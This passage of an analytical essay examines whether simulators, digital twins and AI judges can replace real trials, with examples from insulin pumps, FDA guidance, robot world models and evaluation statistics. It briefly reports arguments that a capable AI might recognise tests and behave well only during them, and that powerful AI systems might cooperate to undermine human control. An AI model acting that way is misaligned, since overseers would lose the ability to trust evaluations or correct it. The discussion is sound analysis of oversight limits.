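Reed's more speculative argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal their preferences for a product only through what they do in the market. Reed concludes that data on those preferences don't exist until someone offers the product, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't generate them. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning for each twelve-hour game, but his plan is useless about five minutes in, once the other players start making choices.

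The argument from Hayek works better for markets than for bodies. Insulin's effect on glucose doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and researchers can measure it in some patients and use the result to predict it in others. A teenager's decision about whether to keep wearing a pump whose alarms wake her at night is closer to Reed's case. A simulator could therefore accurately predict a controller's effect on the body and still be a poor guide to how well the product will work.

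Reed also rejects Forethought's idea that AI could perfect a learning algorithm inside a data center. He argues that nobody can tell which of two learning algorithms is better without trying them on varied real problems. The transformer, which moved from text to images and sound, is a partial counterexample. But people wrote that text about the real world, so the example doesn't show that simulated problems would have been enough.

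The strongest reply to these arguments about speed is that some simulators already save months of waiting, as the diabetes simulator does by replacing animal tests. Whether this works more widely depends mainly on whether simulators stay accurate for designs unlike those they were built on. If they do across most of engineering and medicine, the speed limit will apply mainly to markets and institutions. Even a perfect simulator would save little time overall if most of the delay came from recruiting patients or persuading hospitals to change their habits.

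### When checking costs more than doing

The doubt about trust would remain even if every simulator were fast. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI does more and more of the work while people's ability to check it hardly grows. They rank all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In a slightly simplified notation, the main quantities for the task at position i are:

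- c_A(i) = i / K, the cost of having AI do the task. K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI.
- c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S, the cost of having a person check the result. Here w is the wage, t(i) is the time until the real outcome becomes known, and S is the stock of human experience.
- B, the most that anyone will pay to have the task checked.

AI is cheaper than a human worker when its cost for a task, c_A, is below the wage, w, and people can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is below B. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks that meet the first condition and the share that meet the second. Waiting for a result raises the cost of checking even if the checker has nothing to do in the meantime, because someone remains liable for any undiscovered mistake. Experience lowers the cost because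 an expert can often foresee how a plan will turn out.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the wage is 1, the checking budget is 0.4 and S is 10. Suppose also that people learn the outcome of the easiest task at once and that of the hardest after ten years, so t(i) = 10i. Checking task i then costs i, so people can afford to check the easiest 40% of tasks. If K is 0.3, AI is cheaper than a person for the easiest 30%, and people can check everything it does.

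| Illustration | AI can do cheaply | People can afford to check | AI does, with no affordable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, K = 0.3 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| K triples to 0.9 | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| K = 0.9 and S falls from 10 to 8 | 90% | 32% | 58% |
| K = 0.9, S = 10, and a simulator halves the wait for outcomes | 90% | 80% | 10% |

After K triples, people can check fewer than half of the tasks that AI does. Losing a fifth of human experience makes the shortage worse. Halving the wait almost removes it, which is the model's strongest argument for virtual testing. But t(i) is the wait to learn the actual outcome, and a simulator only predicts that outcome. If doctors can rely on a simulator's results for an insulin controller, the wait falls from six months to minutes. If they can't, the company may report that 80% of the work has passed a check when the true figure is still 40%.

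Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because companies can keep buying computing power, while experience depends on people's time. Experts usually learn by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. In their model, experience settles at S = (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m is time spent on routine work, T_sim is time spent practicing on simulations and d is the rate at which skill fades. Simulation can therefore help by training human checkers. They warn that this help is limited because AI can also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Experts' corrections also become training data, which helps AI take over more of their work.

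Companies use AI even when checking is scarce, because they save money as soon as AI is cheaper than a worker, and other people often bear part of the cost when unchecked work fails. In the model, the waste is X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work AI does, s is the share of that work people can reliably check, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the AI's behavior matches what people intended. Suppose AI does 900 hours of work in the second row of the table. People can check 400 of those hours, so if τ is 0.9, the waste is 0.1 × 500, or 50 hours. A company that pays for the waste has a reason to spend more on checking, but one that pays for almost none of it does best by checking as little as it can, which keeps its costs below those of more careful competitors.

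Companies could use AI to check AI, and this would get cheaper as computing power grew. Catalini and colleagues regard this as a trap, because an AI checker similar to the AI that produced the work may miss the same mistakes. More work would then appear to have passed a check while its real quality declined. They assume, rather than measure, a large penalty for shared mistakes. Their whole model is theoretical, and the widening gap follows largely from assuming that computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't. The model makes the worry precise, but it isn't evidence that the gap is widening as predicted.

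Catalini and colleagues also provide the best reply to their own warning. People don't need to understand how an AI found an answer if they can check it easily, and they give mathematical proofs and the folded shapes of proteins as examples. Protein shapes are harder to check because confirming them takes laboratory work. Governments can also make companies liable for failures, which raises B, and better monitoring can reveal mistakes sooner, which lowers t(i).

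The model predicts that companies will hire expert checkers where failure is expensive or regulators are strict, as in healthcare. The warning therefore applies less to insulin pumps than to products whose failures cost their makers little. People disagree about whether a virtual tester's mistakes are independent enough of the generator's for a pass to be useful evidence. If the tester is an AI, its users also need a reason to trust it besides another AI's approval.

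### A tester that knows less than the generator

People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans also object that a simulator contains only the causes its builders knew about. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry from Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, illustrates this with the example of cooling a house. Someone from the 10th century could have suggested moving to a cooler place or running a stream through the living room. Even with the blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't have expected it to work, because they didn't know about electricity or the relation between pressure and temperature. An AI that understood more than people do could likewise propose designs that people wouldn't expect to work.

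If someone in the 10th century had built a simulator of houses, it would have included shade and streams but not refrigeration, so it would have predicted that an air conditioner did nothing. People using it to look for new ideas would have missed one invention. The error would have been worse in a safety test. If the air conditioner also leaked a poisonous gas that nobody knew about, the simulator would have left out the gas too, and the design would have seemed harmless.

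Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses a similar example, in which people from the 11th century don't recognize a sketch of the machine as a good solution "without running the air conditioner" or hearing how it works. But they could run it and feel the cold air without knowing any physics. A physical trial can reveal a design's effects even if nobody can explain them, while a simulator can't reveal effects its builders left out. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to virtual tests than to physical ones.

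Yudkowsky doubts that physical trials will be enough for the most capable AI systems. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he writes that science usually has "an unbounded time budget and unlimited retries". He thinks people could make such systems safe if they had a hundred years and could keep trying. As an example of slow progress, he notes that neural networks mostly used the sigmoid function for decades before researchers found and popularized a better one, the ReLU. But he expects people to have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a failure could leave nobody able to try again. He also argues that nobody can judge an AI's plans by inspecting them, because the plans act through a world that people understand only in part.

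Whether a failed trial can be retried depends on how severe the failure is. Doctors can stop an insulin controller trial that goes badly and test a better version later, but a retry would be impossible if a system's first serious failure were irreversible. Small trials also become less informative if a capable AI can recognize them and behave well only while they last.

How much a generator can surprise its tester also varies by subject. *Strong uncontainability* points out that even a very intelligent opponent can't do anything surprising in tic-tac-toe, and that chemists know enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less predictable, and people have found many unexpected ways to influence one another. One response is to limit what the generator may do. A controller that can only choose an insulin dose within fixed limits affects the patient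 only through insulin, which researchers understand fairly well. If it can also send the patient messages, it has many more ways to influence her, and a glucose simulator models none of them. But such limits also exclude some of the best designs, just as a 10th-century rule that allowed only shade and water for cooling would have excluded the air conditioner.

Another response is to have an AI as capable as the generator build the simulator or judge the results. Cotra doubts that people can simply rely on this, because powerful AI systems with aims different from ours might cooperate to undermine human control. Narayanan expects problems to appear first in weaker systems, which would give people time to build defenses with the help of better AI. If no warning came, he thinks it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

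The weaker-tester argument is therefore partly about whether simulators can be accurate for designs that work in ways the simulators' builders didn't know about. If more capable AI testers make up for what simulators get wrong, the question becomes whether those testers share the generator's mistakes or aims.

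## The view that simulation should stretch a small number of real tests

Under a middle view, developers would keep real tests but try to learn more from each one. They would run many virtual tests, run a few real ones on the same cases, and use the differences to correct the virtual results. They wouldn't need to know in advance how accurate the simulator is, because the real tests would measure its error. Engineers already have a procedure for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs, and statisticians have a formula for how much real testing it can save.

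### Deciding how much evidence a simulation needs

The procedure comes from V&V 40, the medical-device standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The standard implicitly assumes that developers will check a model against a purpose-built laboratory test. That works for a model of a metal implant but not for a model of a patient's glucose, so the FDA's 2023 guidance extends the method to animal and clinical data. Pathmanathan presents the method as nine steps.

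Developers first state a narrow question about the real world. For the pump, they might ask whether a new controller causes more low glucose than the patient's current one over a day with three ordinary meals.

They then state the context of use, including the simulator's inputs and any other evidence they will use to answer the question. For the pump question, they would need the 2017 version of the diabetes simulator, because earlier versions can't realistically simulate a whole day, and they should exclude days with exercise from the stated context.

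The third step is to assess the risk of relying on the model. This depends on the model's influence, meaning how much of the answer rests on the simulation, and on the consequence of a wrong answer for patients. The consequence doesn't depend on how good the model is. The same simulator can therefore need very different amounts of evidence, as these illustrative ratings for the pump show:

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Consequence of an error |
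|---|---|---|
| Choosing five of twenty controllers for further testing | High | Low, because later tests can still catch a bad controller |
| Supporting a supervised trial, along with laboratory tests of the pump | Medium | Medium, because staff can treat low glucose quickly |
| Replacing the six-month trial | High | High, because a patient could have severe low glucose while asleep at home |

In the fourth step, developers choose the evidence they will collect. The FDA recommends checking the code for errors, estimating the numerical error in its solutions, and showing that the model can reproduce real-world behavior. A close fit to the data used to tune the model can help, but it usually supplements a comparison with independent data.

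The fifth step sets how rigorous each check should be, with more rigor for riskier uses. A laboratory comparison, for example, might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical conclusion. Developers then explain why the planned evidence would be enough, and preferably ask for the FDA's opinion before collecting it. The last three steps are to carry out the plan, judge whether the results are adequate, and write a report. When developers judge adequacy, an error of one percentage point may be acceptable if a controller meets its safety limit by ten points, but not if it meets the limit by half a point.

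A virtual trial combines several models, and a mistake in any of them could make the result wrong. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (2024), by scientists from the FDA, industry and universities, therefore recommends checking each model separately before checking them together. An insulin pump trial needs models of the body, the sensor, the pump and the patient's habits. If the body model underestimates how much low glucose occurs and the sensor model overestimates it, the errors could cancel out on old data but not with a new controller.

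The procedure doesn't produce a numerical score for credibility. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser who took part in Pathmanathan's webinar, said that deciding how much checking is enough often depends on a justification, which can be somewhat subjective. The guidance covers only models built on physical or physiological equations. It could cover the equations in a hybrid model, but developers would have to justify a machine-learned part another way.

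Someone at the webinar asked whether a company could win approval for a device in the FDA's highest risk class using computer models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, said this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". He expected combining real and simulated trial data to be easier, though still difficult.

### Correcting a simulator with real cases

Suppose 40 pump users wear a new controller for six months. The developers have enough earlier records to build a digital twin of each user, and of 2,000 similar users who never wear the controller. They run the controller on all the twins, with these made-up results:

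- The 2,000 twins spend an average of 76% of the time in the target glucose range.
- The twins of the 40 trial participants average 75%.
- The 40 participants themselves average 70%.

The simulator overestimated the controller's performance by five percentage points for the people whose real results are available. The developers therefore subtract five points from 76% and estimate that the controller would achieve 71% across the whole population.

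Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. Let Y be the real result for a case and f the simulated one, with n paired cases and N cases that have only a simulated result:

estimate = average of f over the N cases + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

variance = (variance of f) / N + (variance of Y − f) / n

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Survey statisticians have long used much the same correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and showed that the intervals remain valid whichever machine-learning system supplies the predictions.

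The second term in the variance usually matters most, because real cases are scarce. Suppose patients' results and their twins' results each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The difference between a patient and their twin then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The 40 real results alone would give an interval of about ±3.1 points, but adding the twins narrows it to about ±1.5. Real tests alone would need about 180 patients to match that.

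The correction completely removes a constant bias, such as every twin's prediction being exactly five points too optimistic. The remaining error comes from a simulator whose predictions are too optimistic for some people and too pessimistic for others.

The method needs real and simulated versions of the same cases, which the Virginia and Padova simulator doesn't provide by itself. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* distinguishes virtual patients that copy a particular person from synthetic ones, whose parameters modelers draw from a statistical distribution. The simulator's 300 standard patients are synthetic, so developers can compare them with real patients only as a group. To calculate the difference between a real patient's result and a simulated one, they would first have to build a virtual copy of that patient.

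Modelers also cannot use the 40 trial results to tune the twins. If they did, the twins would match those people unusually well, and the correction would understate the error for everyone else. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes it a condition of the method that the predictions come from a model built independently of the data used for the correction.

### How many real tests the correction saves

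A poor simulator can make the simple formula less precise than using the real tests alone. Statisticians prevent this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight λ, which is smaller for a weaker simulator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic scores of AI output, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

With unlimited simulation, the variance of f divided by N disappears. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and r is their case-by-case correlation, the remaining variance is:

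(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n. Real tests alone would give σ_Y²/n, so each real test combined with simulation is worth 1/(1 − r²) real tests without it.

| Case-by-case correlation, r | Value of each real test | Real patients needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 102 |
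| 0.9 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4 |

The savings are small until the simulator is very good. The last row is unrealistic, because four patients couldn't establish that the correlation was 0.99. Developers need a rough estimate of r before they plan a trial. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for choosing the sample size, and warns that treating predictions as real results makes a planned study too small.

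The benefit of running more simulations soon levels off. At r = 0.9, ten simulated cases for every real one make each real test worth 3.8 tests without simulation, a hundred make it worth 5.05, and an infinite number make it worth 5.3. Beyond a hundred, a faster computer adds almost nothing, and only a more accurate simulator would greatly reduce the number of patients needed.

This r differs from the predictive validity that Ma and colleagues measured by comparing the success rates of several robot policies. A simulator might rank twenty controllers correctly because it predicts the average patient well, but predict poorly which patients will do badly on any one of them. It would then have high predictive validity but would only slightly reduce the number of real patients needed for testing.

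The correction can also do harm when there are very few real cases, because developers have to estimate λ from the same cases. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for normally distributed data, the correction is worthwhile only if r is at least 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.35 with ten real cases and 0.16 with forty. A useful simulator should easily meet this threshold. More complicated questions need more data. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used corrected AI labels to estimate how several factors affect an outcome, and found that the methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

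Simulation reduces the number of patients needed, but each patient's trial takes just as long. If the 40 people have to wear the controller for six months, the result still takes six months, though recruiting 40 people should be quicker than recruiting 200.

### Robots and a fixed number of trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the method to test programs that control robot arms. Its system, SureSim, selects some environments at random for real trials, builds a simulated copy of each, and runs the program in both. It then uses the paired results to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. Building the copies adds a source of error that is absent when a language model labels the same sentences as a person, because the simulator only approximates the table, lighting and objects in the real room.

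Simulation may save fewer real trials than a high rate of agreement with real results suggests. If a policy succeeds in 70% of real trials and 70% of simulated ones, and the two results match in 85% of environments, their correlation, r, is only about 0.64. Developers would still need about 59 real trials to learn as much as they would from 100 without simulation.

Developers can also get more from real trials by choosing them carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests policies on real robots with a limit of 100 trials, varying the camera's viewpoint, the table's height and the object's position. A surrogate model uses the results so far to predict how the policy will do in untried arrangements, and a selection rule then picks the next trial. This avoids running trials with predictable results. But the selected trials aren't a random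 sample, so developers can't use their results directly in the simple correction formula.

Simulation can also show which real trial is worth running. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a project that tested two implanted defibrillators on more than 11,000 simple heart models. The results matched those of a human trial, which had contradicted its organizers' hypothesis. The simulation came after the trial, but a similar one beforehand might have led the organizers to reconsider their hypothesis.

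### Smaller control groups

A randomized trial compares patients on a new treatment with a control group, who often receive the existing one. Digital twins can reduce the number of controls needed. Before treatment begins, developers use each participant's twin to predict how that person would do on the existing treatment. They then compare how far each group's results differ from the predictions. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, the twins' errors should be about the same in both groups and cancel out on average.

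If the twins predict equally well in both groups, this also multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect by 1 − r². Suppose a trial would otherwise need 200 patients in each group. If developers keep 200 on the new treatment and shrink only the control group, they can get the same precision with 120 controls at r = 0.5 and about 69 at r = 0.7. Patients might be more willing to join a trial that gives them a better chance of receiving the new treatment.

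Dropping the control group and relying on the twins' predictions alone, as some developers may want to do, would lose the protection of randomization. If the twins underpredicted time in range under the existing controller by five points, a new controller that was no better would seem to improve it by five points.

Developers can also add virtual patients to a trial without pairing them with real ones. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a Bayesian method for doing this, which its inventors applied to fractures in the wires of implanted heart devices. The more closely the simulation agrees with the trial, the more real patients the virtual ones count as, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose 2 of 100 real patients have a fracture, while the simulation predicts a rate of 4% and counts as 50 patients. Pooling them gives 4 fractures in 150, or 2.7%. The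 method treats a simulation that predicts too many failures more leniently than one that predicts too few.

This pooling reduces a simulator's influence when it disagrees with the trial but, unlike the paired correction, doesn't remove the simulator's bias. It also relies on the trial being large enough to reveal a disagreement. Two fractures in 100 patients are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so simulators that predict quite different rates could all appear to agree with the trial. The check is therefore weakest in small trials, where extra virtual patients would be most useful.

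### When the tester is no better than what it tests

The same statistics apply when AI evaluators grade the work of other AI models, with human labels in place of real trials. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge gives a biased score even on an unlimited number of answers. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time would score only 86%, because the judge would reject a tenth of the correct answers, while one that is right 20% of the time would score 26%.

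If developers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the calculation and recover the 95%. They have to estimate those rates from answers that people have marked. By the paper's formula, a judge that is right 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance, needs about forty times as many marked answers as one that is right 90% of the time before the correction reliably reduces the bias.

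In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, any such correction can at most halve the number of true labels developers need, however many answers the judge marks.

Suppose, for example, that the model and the judge each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. In the best case their mistakes never coincide, so they disagree on 20% of questions. The model is wrong in half of those disagreements and the judge in the other half, and someone has to find out which is which. The correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones is then 0.67, which makes each true label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the two always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the judge saves no true labels.

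Dorner and colleagues also tested real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They found savings above a factor of two only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. High accuracy didn't ensure a correct ranking. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the answer key put the ten leading models badly out of order. A better model can lose marks when it correctly answers questions that the judge gets wrong.

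Their mathematics applies to any pass-or-fail test, including a simulation. In the best case, each real test is worth roughly 1 plus the product's failure rate divided by the tester's error rate. Suppose a controller causes dangerously low glucose on 1% of nights:

- A simulator that misjudges 5% of nights makes each real night worth about 1.2.
- A simulator that misjudges 1% of nights makes it worth about 2.
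- A simulator that misjudges 0.1% of nights makes it worth about 11.

As products become safer, testers have to become more accurate just to replace the same share of real tests. The limit doesn't apply to a tester that makes errors less often than the product fails. For example, a judge that runs a program and checks its output may be far more reliable than the model that wrote the program.

### Failures too rare to appear in the trial

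Averages such as time in range are much easier to estimate than the rates of rare disasters. If a failure happens to a fraction p of patients, the probability of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n patients without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If none of 40 patients has a seizure from low glucose, the true seizure rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. Showing that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have a seizure requires about 3,000 patients with no seizures among them.

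Simulation doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose none of the 40 twins has a seizure either. Then every difference between a person and their twin is zero, and the usual formula gives the correction no uncertainty. But the simulator could still be missing a danger that affects up to 7.5% of patients, and running a million more twins wouldn't reveal it.

Developers can do better by measuring something that varies even when no failure occurs. Every patient has a lowest glucose reading each night, even if none has a seizure, so 40 patients provide plenty of data on whether the simulator predicts those readings. The developers can then use the simulator to estimate how often glucose would fall far enough to cause a seizure. This estimate depends on the simulator being right about extreme readings, which may not occur in the trial.

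*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes simulations of Medtronic's Micra, a small pacemaker that sits inside the heart and holds on with four metal hooks. The beating heart bends the hooks, and a fracture could take years to appear. Engineers combined data on metal fatigue with the range of conditions the hooks might meet, and simulated 50 million patients. They also used images from real patients to confirm the failure rate. This is a good use of simulation because engineers understand how metal fatigues. But the simulations don't cover faults with other causes, such as an infection.

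### Corrections for cases that nobody sampled

The basic method assumes that the paired cases and the simulated-only cases come from the same population. If all 40 trial participants are adults, their results don't show how wrong the simulator is about teenagers. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to handle certain differences between the two groups. If 10% of the participants are teenagers but 30% of future users will be, developers can give the teenagers' results more weight. They can't do that if the trial included no teenagers. Volunteers may also follow instructions more carefully than other patients, and a twin built from glucose records might not show the difference.

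The correction is also specific to one controller. Another controller that gives insulin earlier, or in larger doses, may push patients into conditions where the simulator makes different errors. If every new controller needs its own paired cases, and a generator proposes twenty a day, testing them all would require 4,000 new volunteers a day at 200 per controller. With twins and a correlation of 0.9, it would still require about 760 a day. Developers could test far more controllers by reusing a correction from earlier ones, but only if the simulator's errors stayed much the same as the designs changed.

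## Whether a simulator stays accurate for designs unlike those it was built on

Developers check a simulator against existing designs and then use it to judge new ones. If a generator makes a small change to a known insulin controller, the old check probably still applies. But if the new controller works differently, the simulator may be wrong about the feature that makes it different.

### Why simulators go wrong

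**Numerical errors** occur even when every equation is right, because a computer usually advances a simulation in small steps. Suppose the insulin in a patient's blood halves every hour, so 25% of a dose remains after two hours. The simplest calculation method treats the rate of loss as constant during each step. It gives 24.8% with one-minute steps but 18% with half-hour steps, which makes the insulin seem to wear off too soon. Developers can find these errors without patients by shortening the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. They need to repeat the check for new designs, because steps short enough for a controller that changes the dose once an hour may be too long for one that delivers insulin in short bursts.

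**Wrong parameters** are incorrect numbers in equations that otherwise have the right form. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the simulator assumes 40, the prediction is off by 10 after one unit and by 50 after five. So an error that hardly shows with a controller that gives small doses can be dangerous with one that gives large doses. A new design may also depend on a number that barely mattered before. How quickly insulin starts to work makes little difference to a controller that adjusts the dose gradually, but a lot to one that waits until the patient has begun eating. More measurements can usually fix these errors.

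**Missing mechanisms** are causes that the equations leave out. The 2008 diabetes simulator, for example, left out insulin's stronger effect at low glucose. Changing the parameters can hide such an omission. If the patients in the old data usually walked after dinner and the simulator doesn't include exercise, developers could match the data by making insulin seem stronger in the evening. The simulator would then predict those evenings correctly, but a controller designed on it would give too little insulin to a patient who didn't walk.

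### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to about 15 million. Fallout reached people on inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which absorbs neutrons and produces tritium, another form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion broke lithium-7 apart, releasing more tritium and neutrons.

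The calculations could not have predicted this, however precise they were. The first full-scale American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and no lithium fuel, so calculations could match that test and still be badly wrong about the next design. A laboratory measurement of what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 could have revealed the problem at far lower cost than the bomb did. This is a good argument for physically testing the new ingredient in a design, even when testing the whole design is too expensive.

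Robotics offers better evidence of how often simulators miss something important than one famous failure does, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot and compare the results.

### Comparisons with real robots

The strongest result comes from a world model, a simulator that learns from recordings. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained one on DROID, a large set of recordings from one standard robot setup. The model was then used to test eight policies that already had scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials with the same setup. Each simulated trial began with the camera images from a real one and lasted 30 seconds, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the resulting video from 0 to 5.

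Across 4,186 videos, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.970, about what swapping one pair of neighbors would produce. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Because the RoboArena trials took place outside the environments in the training data, the results are evidence that a world model can handle unfamiliar scenes, although the robot and its cameras were of a familiar kind.

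Part of the accuracy came from working around the simulator's mistakes. Objects in a generated video sometimes vanish, which can make a competent policy fail. Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for these faults in the robot's wrist view, where most of them appear, and to give credit for progress made before a fault. When they graded each trial only as a success or a failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

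Jeon and colleagues also tried the method on places where large-scale robot testing is impractical. They edited 175 starting scenes to look like a spacecraft, a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel and five other settings, which gave 746 usable scenes. The scores again correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard, at 0.970, and the researchers suggest that developers could use the method before sending robots to such places. But nobody ran the robots there, and the leaderboard records performance in ordinary settings, so the result shows only that new scenery barely changed the simulated scores. If weightlessness or rubble would change which policy does best, a high correlation with the ordinary leaderboard would be a sign of error in the simulation.

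Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, compared each policy's results in a world model with its results on a real robot. They built a separate world model for each task from about 600 recorded episodes, which took one person around six hours to collect. They tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile. They ran each policy from the same 20 starting arrangements in the world model and in reality, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated.

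But Wang and colleagues drew those 20 arrangements from the world model's own training distribution, so the comparison provides little evidence of how accurate the model is in unfamiliar situations. Even on these familiar arrangements, the world model scored policies slightly too high on three of the four tasks. Twenty trials are also too few to measure a small bias well, because a policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 46% to 88%.

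They also checked the world models by having people give demonstrations inside them and training policies on the results. In tests that were mostly physical, one type of policy scored 87.9% after training only on simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after training only on real ones. Another type did slightly better with simulated demonstrations, scoring 76.2% compared with 73.6%. A third, π0.5, did much worse with simulated demonstrations, scoring 73.1% compared with 88.8%. The same simulator can evidently be good enough for one design and noticeably worse for another.

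Simulators built on equations did less well in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks in up to three physics simulators and on real robots, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. They changed one thing at a time: how the scene looked, where the objects were, how the instruction was worded, or which object the robot had to handle. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real-robot results were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

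Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on what changed. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-robot tests. Its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the scene's appearance changed, and it placed the policy π0-FAST second when it came last on real robots. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on real robots. But in VLA-Arena, moving objects hurt performance far more than replacing them, and the SIMPLER tests included no unfamiliar objects, so a developer relying on either could have spent time fixing a less serious weakness.

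The gap between 0.70 and 0.97 doesn't prove that world models are better than physics simulators. The researchers made only five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and change, so luck affected the real rankings too. A random ordering of five policies would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time. Correlations also tend to be higher when the policies differ widely in ability, because almost any simulator will rank a good policy above a very bad one.

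### Comparisons with another simulator

Other impressive results come from comparing one simulator with another. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested their world model against LIBERO, a physics simulator for robot tasks. They ran eight policies of clearly different ability, with LIBERO success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, each from the same 300 starting positions in both simulators. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates were within 7 percentage points of LIBERO's.

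They also tried a simpler world model as a baseline. Its correlation with LIBERO was 0.91, which sounds good, but it badly underrated the three best policies:

| Success rate in LIBERO | Baseline's error | Baseline's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | −12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | −12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | −18.3 points | 66.7% |

The baseline makes the best policy look like the worst of the three. It could separate weak policies from strong ones, but it would have misled a developer choosing among the strong ones, the choice developers face late in a project. Davies and colleagues make the same point about choosing between versions of a policy. They also say that they could compare every test in which a policy interacted with PrimeSim only with a simulator, and that how well PrimeSim can substitute for trials on physical robots is still an open question.

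*BWM* (2026) describes another world model and reports a correlation of 0.908 between its results and those on physical robots. That figure is for one policy across six tasks, so it shows that the world model predicted which tasks were hard for that policy, but not whether it could rank different policies. To compare policies, the BWM team used a physics simulator.

None of these studies covers the situation a powerful generator would create. Most of the policies they tested learned by imitating people, so they move somewhat like the robots in the recordings. An AI that searched freely for the fastest way to clear a table might throw the plates, and a world model trained without recordings of plates breaking would have little basis for predicting the result.

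### What a high correlation can hide

As with controllers and patients, a simulator can rank policies well and still predict single trials badly. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of real trials and 60% of simulated ones, but which simulated trials fail is unrelated to which real ones fail. The simulated and real outcomes would then match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Yet if the simulator gets every policy's average right, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across policies is 1.

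Ma and colleagues therefore had people grade individual simulated episodes from 0 to 3. Grades of 2 and 3 required the simulated outcome to match the real one. Some popular automatic measures of video quality were misleading. A measure of how stable the background looked had a correlation of −0.45 with the human grades, because a world model can keep the background perfectly stable by producing a still picture, whatever the robot does.

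Averaging error over a whole image can also hide errors in the few places that matter. *Compression Forcing* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) compared world models that differed in how they compressed past images. Three of them had almost the same score on a standard measure of error across the whole image, but in two of these, errors built up around the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. The third stayed much more accurate there.

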